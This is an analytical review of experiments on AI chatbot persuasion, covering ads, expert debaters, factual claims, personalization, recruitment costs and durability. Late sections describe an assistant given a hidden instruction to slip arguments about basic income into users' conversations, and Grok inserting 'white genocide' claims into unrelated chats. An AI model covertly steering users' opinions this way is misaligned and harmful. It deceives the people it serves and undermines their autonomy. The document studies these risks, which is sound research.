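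People can rate a candidate more warmly without changing their vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle said that the chatbot changes how people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they feel about their own. Still, about one in 25 American participants and one in ten Canadian and Polish participants reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. If those figures exclude people who would have changed their intention anyway, even the American figure is several times the 0.7 percentage points that Coppock and colleagues found for a campaign advertisement.

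Comparisons like that one are risky because the participants and questions were different. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment, with 12,988 Americans in August 2025. Joshua Kalla had also run many of the canvassing experiments, so he was unlikely to expect large effects. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a video of up to a minute raised support by 13.5 percentage points (this time meaning the share of people in favor), and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier experiment to get an estimate of 5.9 percentage points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

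An ordinary video moved 13.5% of viewers, which should make anyone cautious about the size of all these numbers. Nobody thinks campaign videos move the public that much. Policy questions, immediate measurement and attentive viewers evidently make any message look strong, including a chatbot's. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the video's is more informative, and it was about 1.5 on one issue and 2.3 on the other. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people, since they wrote 614 words in a typical conversation.

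In November, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error overlap, although Claude also did best and Grok generally worst in August. For a persuader, these differences may matter less than the fact that four competing companies all sell a model that can persuade people.

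### AI against skilled human persuaders

An AI that is more persuasive than a short video may still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Their website paired each participant with either a human or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without revealing which. In the first three experiments, the pair discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

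The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as they could. They held a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited back the best tenth. They also brought in 56 elite debaters. Four were former world champions, and the rest had all made the semifinals or better at a big international contest. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, but here they had to type, so the experiment didn't test how well they persuade people face to face.

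| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 |

AI's own effect was about 14 points in the first two experiments. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten proposals. The highest estimated effect for any individual human was 9.9 points, so the human averages don't hide a few people who were as persuasive as AI.

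For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

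The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. People talked with the slowed AI for as many turns as before, so boredom didn't cause the drop.

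At human speed, then, AI is about as good as some of the best debaters in the world, and at its natural speed it is better. The results of *This House Debates AI* (2026) are consistent with this. Independent raters judged Oxford-style debates between a language model and human experts, and the model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of 21 debaters. Formal debates normally give both sides equal time, which would remove most of the advantage of writing faster.

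### The number of claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed helps because it lets AI make more factual claims, meaning statements that can be checked, whether or not they are true. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when held to human limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI that made similar numbers of claims.

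The experiments of 2025 fit this account. Of the eight instructions tested in the *Science* study, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, as Science in Poland reports.

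None of this evidence quite isolates the effect of the claims themselves. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and gave people longer to think of objections. Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding facts might make a chatbot worse at conversation generally. They also tested the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When they had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with more persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action was, although a chatbot may do this mainly with people who already seem convinced.

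The amount of information AI provides probably explains much of its persuasive advantage over people who type slowly, but it is less certain that providing more information would make any given chatbot more persuasive.

Claims don't have to be true to be persuasive. In the *Science* study, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to use facts. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News that a chatbot needing endless facts will eventually "run out of good ones". Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

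In the experiments with expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. This is a problem for the theory of evolved vigilance. Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments fits the success of factual persuasion, but participants mostly failed to notice when the facts were wrong. They would have needed to look the claims up, and few people can check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

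### From opinions to actions

Advertisers and campaigns ultimately want people to act, and people can express agreement on a rating scale without giving anything up. In the fourth experiment with expert humans, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers, paid £140 an hour, from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

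Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference came partly from more people giving, but mostly from larger gifts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. A £1 windfall is easy to give away, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would be three times as good at getting a monthly donation from somebody's salary.

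*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on petition signing with 14,779 people in Britain. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, tree protection and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. A conversation with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

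The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. But the results for individual instructions also suggest that opinions and actions respond to different things. An instruction to give information about the issue was among the best of the eight for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. The instruction with the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine several methods, including helping people plan when and how they would act.

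Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Election campaigns similarly have two separate tasks, converting opponents and getting supporters to vote.

So a company can't assume that a chatbot trained to change opinions will also sell more of its product. Advertisers have made this mistake by treating clicks as sales. But every version in the second experiment raised signatures by at least 16 percentage points, so the method may matter less than getting people to have the conversation.

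### Paid participants and lasting effects

Participants in all of these experiments were paid, and they may have inflated the effects by answering carelessly or by saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This would distort the absolute effects more than the comparison between humans and AI, because participants didn't know which they were talking to and had the same reason to please the researchers either way.

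Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such answers should not last for months. In September 2026 they contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals, typically ten months after the conversation.

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

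At the follow-up, AI was still 1.5 points ahead (interval 0.5 to 2.4). People who had merely been polite to the researchers would have little reason to give a slightly different opinion so much later, so the follow-up supports a lasting effect of about 2 points. It can't establish that all of the original 13 points reflected sincere changes of opinion, because politeness and forgetting would produce the same decline. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan for the follow-up in advance, as they had for the main experiments.

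Studies that followed up sooner found more of the effect remaining. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month in the American election experiment. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect on giving nor the canvassers' was detectable.

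Few persuaders have achieved even a two-point change out of 100 after so long. If ratings of the proposals have a standard deviation of about 25 points, that change is just under 0.08 SD, about the effect deep canvassing still had after four months. Nobody has yet tested whether people would keep more of the change if they talked to a persuasive chatbot repeatedly.

The durability of the effects doesn't address the concern that participants engaged because they were paid. People who would never choose to discuss policy with a stranger for 14 minutes may respond differently if they end up in such a conversation, and most would presumably leave it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge both points. In ordinary life, people can also hear from the other side.

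### A cheap technique with strong effects

Once a conversation has begun, AI is the kind of cheap, powerful technique that the market-efficiency argument rules out. Its immediate effects are larger than those of advertisements and expert humans in the same experiments, and some of the change in opinion lasts for months.

AI is also very cheap per conversation. At full speed, it wrote a little under 2,000 words in a typical exchange, which would cost about 10 cents at a hypothetical price of $50 per million words. A canvasser on $15 an hour costs $3.50 for the same 14 minutes and is less persuasive. Even the participants, at about £12 an hour, earned £2.80 each, far more than the AI would cost.

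Barnes points out that machines can supply the time for conversation. In the experiments, the machine was also more persuasive per minute. When slowed down, it lost that advantage but still matched coached champions, and it could talk to any number of people at once.

These experiments refute the confident version of the carry-over step, which holds that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tools. If human resistance to persuasion were the main obstacle, a better messenger should have made little difference, but it made a large one. The experiments don't refute the argument as people made it in 2018, when nobody could buy a program like this.

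A defender of the argument can still say that some obstacle prevents persuaders from using the technique widely. The most obvious one is that a chatbot can affect only people who talk to it. If a campaign's chatbot moves those people by 10 points but only one voter in 100 talks to it, the average voter moves by 0.1 points, which no affordable field experiment could detect.

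## Whether personalization adds to persuasion

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns personalization, which means fitting a message to what the persuader knows about the recipient. The term covers at least three abilities. A persuader can choose or write a message using data gathered in advance, such as a voter's age, party or personality. A chatbot can respond to what someone says during a conversation. An assistant that someone uses every day can draw on months of memory and any trust built up in that time.

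Tailoring, conversation and long-term influence each challenge a different premise of the market-efficiency argument. Advertisers and campaigns have had data on individuals for years, so if tailoring messages to that data were very powerful, they would have had to overlook it, and the discovery premise would be false. They knew about conversation but couldn't pay enough people to talk with everyone they wanted to reach, so a chatbot that responds as well as a canvasser would make the scaling premise false. Influence that builds up over months would be a problem for the visibility premise, because most experiments last a few minutes and would miss it.

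### Messages chosen from data

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose one advertisement moves Democrats by 3 percentage points (pp) and Republicans by 1 pp, and another does the reverse. In an evenly divided electorate, either advertisement alone has an average effect of 2 pp. Showing each party the advertisement that moves it more raises the average to 3 pp, a gain of 50%. However, Coppock and colleagues found that campaign advertisements had similar effects on different kinds of voters, which suggests that there isn't much to gain from targeting.

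In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues directly measured the gain from personalization, in experiments described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people. The advertisements concerned either an immigration bill or universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. They used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people either the advertisement with the best overall results, a random one, or the one the model picked for them.

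Tappin and his co-authors found that choosing which advertisement to show people by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using as many as four characteristics added nothing. The gain also varied a lot between the two policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even random advertisements moved opinion on basic income, while opinion on immigration shifted clearly only with targeting. Targeting can therefore matter, but a 70% gain on an effect of 1 percentage point adds only 0.7 percentage points.

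More data may help in commerce. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* reports an experiment with messages that encouraged people to choose efficient light bulbs. With the best single message, the estimated energy intensity of the bulbs was 1.88. Choosing each person's message using twenty facts about them reduced it to 1.84, but using ten facts reduced it by only 0.01, or a little over half a percent of energy use. A shop with detailed records might therefore gain something that a campaign with a voter list can't, though the gain is modest.

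Tappin's model could only choose among existing advertisements. A language model can write a new one for each reader, and in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. In July 2023 they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans. Some people got a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a generic message, or one tailored to facts that weren't true of them. The table gives the effect of each type of message on support for a policy position, compared with reading no message.

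| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 points | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO they did significantly worse. A message based on nine facts was no more persuasive than a message based on one.

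Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument for a policy may work best for nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe or stereotyped their members. Tappin's model had an advantage because it learned from thousands of real responses, while GPT-4 had to guess from a description. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment is therefore a better test of GPT-4's guesses than of tailoring in general.

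### Why the studies disagree

The choice of comparison can reverse a study's conclusion. In the table, messages tailored to the reader were 1.7 points more persuasive than messages tailored to false facts about the reader, but 1.4 points less persuasive than generic messages. A researcher who compared only the first two would have reported a benefit from tailoring. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) compared targeted anti-Biden advertisements with randomly chosen ones. A targeting model can do better than random choice just by avoiding bad advertisements, which a campaign could do without data on individuals.

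Estimates of personalization's effect also depend on how a study measures persuasion. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in four studies that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personalities. They calculated that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they counted as persuaded anyone who rated an advertisement above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Somebody can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind, so 2,490 is probably much too high as an estimate of votes.

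In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) added pop-up warnings to advertisements tailored to personality. Across three studies, the tailored advertisements kept an advantage despite the warnings. If that holds for actual changes of mind, audiences may discount tailoring more slowly than they discounted false claims about patent medicines.

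The most striking evidence that personal data adds to persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing agreement with its side, enough to turn an even chance into a 64% chance. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters who had the facts did no better than those who didn't.

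Only the comparison between GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates personalization, and the difference was barely significant (*P* = 0.04). Each version debated only about 150 people. Small-sample estimates that barely reach significance are often too high, so the true gain is probably smaller. The debates also differed from most AI conversations because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Knowing the audience may help a persuader more when there is room for only one argument instead of twenty.

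Much larger experiments found little benefit. In the *Science* study of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization:

1. They gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it.
2. They trained chatbots on earlier conversations that included such information, along with facts such as the participant's age and party.
3. They gave the same information to the model that picked the most persuasive reply.

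Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), which made the average conversation about 5% more persuasive. No method of personalizing added more than 1 point. The study included newer models than GPT-4, which counts against the idea that tailoring had failed only because the early models were bad at it. But models have improved a great deal since the study and may now make better use of the same data.

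Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit when they compared tailored and generic messages written by GPT-4. Their two experiments had about 3,700 participants in total, enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. They would have missed a gain as small as the one in the *Science* study, so the two results are compatible.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) asked 2,877 Americans about their moral values, such as authority and fairness, then had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with half of them, using arguments that matched each person's values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure, but much of the gain had gone a week later. The comparison group had no conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the matching helped. Conversations that matched a person's values more closely tended to persuade more, but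 the study didn't randomize how close the match was, and people who were easier to persuade may also have been easier to match.

### Responding during a conversation

A chatbot with no data on someone can still learn about them during a conversation. All the chatbots in the *Science* study could do this, including the ones that Hackenburg and colleagues counted as unpersonalized, so the gain of 0.43 points measures only the effect of having data in advance. If people state their main objection in their first message, also knowing their age and party may make a chatbot little more persuasive.

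In the same study, a conversation had an advantage of about 3 points over a fixed message. That is a rough upper limit on the effect of responding, unless some of what works in a fixed message stops working in a conversation. The effect is probably smaller, because a nine-minute conversation also holds people's attention for longer and gives them more information.

It is hard to say how much of the 3-point difference comes from information. If each factual claim adds about 0.3 points, the conversation would need about ten more claims than the message to explain the whole difference. Conversations in the study averaged only 5.6 claims, although the two models in this comparison may have made more. This rough estimate leaves open the possibility that responding to the person also matters.

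The motivational interviews that Argyle and colleagues tested come closer to isolating the effect of responding to the person. GPT-4 asked people about their views and encouraged them to find their own reasons for changing position, without offering arguments or new information. Every approach in the experiments changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, so asking questions persuaded people about as well as giving them arguments. Responding to people can evidently persuade them a little without new information, but it didn't persuade them more than a generic message did.

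Tailoring replies to what the other person has said doesn't seem to explain AI's advantage over skilled people. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to the pace of elite debaters, it could still tailor every reply this way, yet it lost its lead over them. The slowed AI had a persuasive effect of roughly 10 points, and some of this may have come from responding well, but the debaters could do that too.

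Differences among participants also suggest that AI's lead over humans came from the information it provided. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more, as one would expect if AI was telling people things they hadn't heard. The AI's basic strategy was to provide information, whoever it was talking to, and its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

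None of these studies compared the replies a chatbot wrote for a person with replies it had written for somebody else, matched for number of words and claims. That would be a cleaner experiment, because if both kinds of reply persuaded equally well, responding to the individual would add very little.

### Memory and trust

Someone who has used an assistant for a year might treat its opinion more like a friend's than an advertiser's. If so, Barnes's suspicion about the influence of friends and Mercier's exception for trusted sources would both apply, and advertising's weak record would be poor evidence of how persuasive the assistant is.

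Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied how such a relationship begins. They had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the person, and a third had no personal information. Participants noticed the personalization, but their feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose at about the same rate in all three groups, as did their ratings of its competence and usefulness.

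Personalization at first made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But people were also less willing to take advice from the version with memory on the first day, when it had nothing to remember, so the cause may have been its instructions to personalize. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the group whose chatbot had the survey.

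People who had used the chatbot with memory later accepted more of an AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task about household objects, but were no more likely to accept impossible ones. This was one of many comparisons the researchers hadn't planned, so the result may be due to chance. By the end of the study, participants in general were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. If trust grows through repeated use, a popular assistant could become influential even if it remembers nothing about its users.

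None of the chatbots in this study attempted persuasion, and people used them for only five days. An earlier experiment by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, described by Akbulut and colleagues, found that people were more likely to see a chatbot as a friend when it could remember previous chats, but it too measured the relationship rather than persuasion. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant that had imported many users' preferences barely changed their political views, and the effect was not significantly larger among users who trusted it.

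Everyone in that experiment had the same kind of assistant, so the results can't show how much memory adds to persuasion. Researchers would need to give some people assistants with memory and others assistants without it for several months, then have both kinds argue for the same position. The effect of long acquaintance on persuasion is still unknown, and the small effects of giving an assistant data about a person before a single conversation are poor evidence about it.

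### Tailoring compared with reach

Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 10,000 voters and wins over a net 10% of them. The campaign can either tailor the conversations, which raises that to 11%, or find another 10,000 people to talk to.

| | People reached | Effect | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 10,000 | 10 pp | 1,000 |
| With tailoring | 10,000 | 11 pp | 1,100 |
| With twice the reach | 20,000 | 10 pp | 2,000 |

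Tailoring is worth as much here as reaching another 1,000 people. With the 5% improvement from the *Science* study, it would be worth about half that. It could still be worth doing, because if the campaign already has a few facts to tailor with, adding them to a chatbot's instructions costs almost nothing. Buying the data or running a large experiment to learn how to use it is harder to justify.

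Tailoring might also increase reach, if people are more likely to open and reply to a message about their own town or job. The persuasion experiments would have missed this benefit because their participants had already agreed to take part.

The evidence for personalization is strongest when it means responding to a person during a conversation, though even that may add no more than a few points. Tailoring messages with data collected beforehand has produced useful gains in some advertising experiments but very small ones in AI conversations. Advertisers therefore don't seem to have overlooked a powerful way to use the data they already had, and the sceptics of 2018 were probably right to doubt Cambridge Analytica's claims. Chatbots' large effects don't depend on such data, so a persuader who knows nothing about the public can still use a chatbot on anyone willing to talk to it.

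## What it costs to bring AI persuasion to people

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. A campaign that wants the same conversations also has to pay people, or find some who will talk for free. The scaling premise therefore depends on the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated this cost and compared it with the cost of advertising. They first ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 people. In one, either a chatbot or a teacher in a three-minute video argued to participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. In the other experiment, campaign advertisements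 of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer chatbot. The cost analysis therefore treats chatbots and advertisements as equally persuasive, although Chen and colleagues later compared four companies' chatbots and found that more recent models are more persuasive than advertisements.

### Three ways to find people

In February 2025 the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people, or about one account in 260, typed anything to the chatbot. In March the researchers offered $1 for a conversation. The person said nothing in 59% of these chats, and the researchers paid 168 people to get 102 conversations. They also recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies.

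| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column assumes each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 pp, so a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter. These "votes" are answers to a survey question about tuition, and an actual vote for a candidate would probably cost more.

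The AI accounted for only about 5 cents of each conversation's cost. The rest, $2.39 to $3.68, went on finding someone to talk to, which is about what a canvasser earning $15 an hour is paid for ten minutes. If the AI had been free, the cost per vote in the first row would have fallen from $74 to $73.

The second row counts everyone who typed at least one message. Only 73 people typed two or more, and counting just those conversations raises the cost per vote from $53 to about $73. All the Meta figures come from less than $500 of spending, so they are rough.

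The study has since appeared in a journal with almost the same results. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published range as $48 to $75 per voter and the first experiment's size as 5,150 people, down from 5,198.

### Whether chatbots are cheaper than advertisements

Chen and colleagues estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per vote, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But this comparison depends almost entirely on their assumptions about how much of each method's effect would remain outside a survey.

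People in a survey experiment have to watch the advertisement, so Chen and colleagues reduced its effect to allow for real conditions. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. If 1% of a 5 percentage point effect remains, the advertisement gains one supporter per 2,000 viewings, which costs $100 at $50 per thousand viewings.

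They made no such reduction for chatbots. The next table applies the same range of assumptions to both.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per vote, video advertisements | Cost per vote, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 to $123 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

The published comparison takes the advertisements' cost from the bottom row and the chatbots' cost from the top row. When both costs come from the same row, advertisements are 48 to 74 times cheaper, because a viewing costs 5 cents and a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68. Even if chatbots keep their full effect, advertisements are cheaper than chatbots under all three kinds of recruitment once slightly more than 2% of the advertisements' effect survives.

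Treating chatbots and videos equally somewhat underrates chatbots. A chatbot should lose less of its effect outside a survey, because someone who replies to it has at least read part of what it wrote, while a viewer can look away from a video. But it probably still loses some. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than people from Prolific, where the 5 pp estimate came from.

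The experts' median may also overestimate the effect of advertisements. A cost of $7 per vote is far below Spenkuch and Toniatti's $170 per decision for television, and below the roughly $33 per net vote at the optimistic end of Allcott and colleagues' range for Facebook. Those figures come from presidential elections, where voters are harder to persuade than on a tuition policy, but they suggest that 14% is too high for a well-known candidate.

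Some other assumptions make advertisements look too expensive. The $50 price came from practitioners who had bought advertising in the 2024 election, while Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings. At Google's prices, advertisements would cost about $5 to $16 per vote even if only 1% of their effect remained. The experts also estimated how much of the effect would remain a day after viewing, so their estimates already included some fading. Chen and colleagues applied this reduction to an effect that had already faded for five weeks, which counted some of the fading twice.

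The study therefore can't establish which method is cheaper. Newer models are more persuasive, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because a chatbot that persuades twice as well as an advertisement offsets only a small part of a 48-fold difference in cost. Under all these assumptions, though, recruitment, not computing, accounts for nearly all the cost of a chatbot conversation.

### How many people a campaign can recruit

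Even a cheap method can gain only a few votes if it reaches few people. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The researchers estimated that showing the $1 offer to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations with at least two replies, and 57,000 votes. A campaign might get fewer conversations and votes, because a university placed the advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities than to other organizations.

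At the prices in the experiment, reaching those 130 million adults would cost about $4.2 million, a tiny amount in a $15 billion election cycle. A campaign could easily afford a second round, but it would go to people who had mostly ignored the first.

Chen and colleagues conclude that advertisements are easier to scale, although their figures don't clearly show this. By their estimate, a month of YouTube advertising reaches 42 million people and gains 21,000 votes, fewer than the 57,000 the chatbot gains through Meta. The difference again arises because they assume that advertisements keep 1% of the effect measured in surveys and chatbots keep all of it. If both keep 14%, YouTube advertising gains 294,000 votes and the chatbot about 8,000. Their conclusion is probably right, but it depends on treating the two more equally than they do.

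### An assistant with a hidden opinion

A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to recruit people to talk to it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball. A company could try something similar more subtly, and Velez and colleagues built their own assistant to test how well that would work.

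In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to take a survey and try the assistant. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000, even though the study paid people to take part. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and it could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. After participants had used it for at least four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

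- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot in the final survey.

The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the sentences fitted naturally. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

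Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy target. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have some reason to promote it, as a response to unemployment their products cause.

| Outcome (95% interval) | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
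|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, treated as a ballot measure | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of hidden persuasion on attitudes is statistically significant only in a preplanned one-sided test, which measures evidence of change in the intended direction. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect.

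Timing favors the open conversation in this comparison, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it when the hidden effect was so small. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, roughly 40% to 55% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks, depending on the measure. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall to between 0.14 and 0.20 SD, still at least four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

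### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The assistant rarely had a chance to make its argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and a list of suggested economic topics to everyone's assistant, but by the end 40% still hadn't seen a mention.

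The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see one. When they tried the instruction on the opening messages of earlier conversations, the assistant brought up basic income in 23% to 30% of them. That test may have overestimated how often the subject would come up because the conversations dated from weeks when the researchers were setting tasks such as looking up economic data, whereas people who chose their own topics mostly talked about other things.

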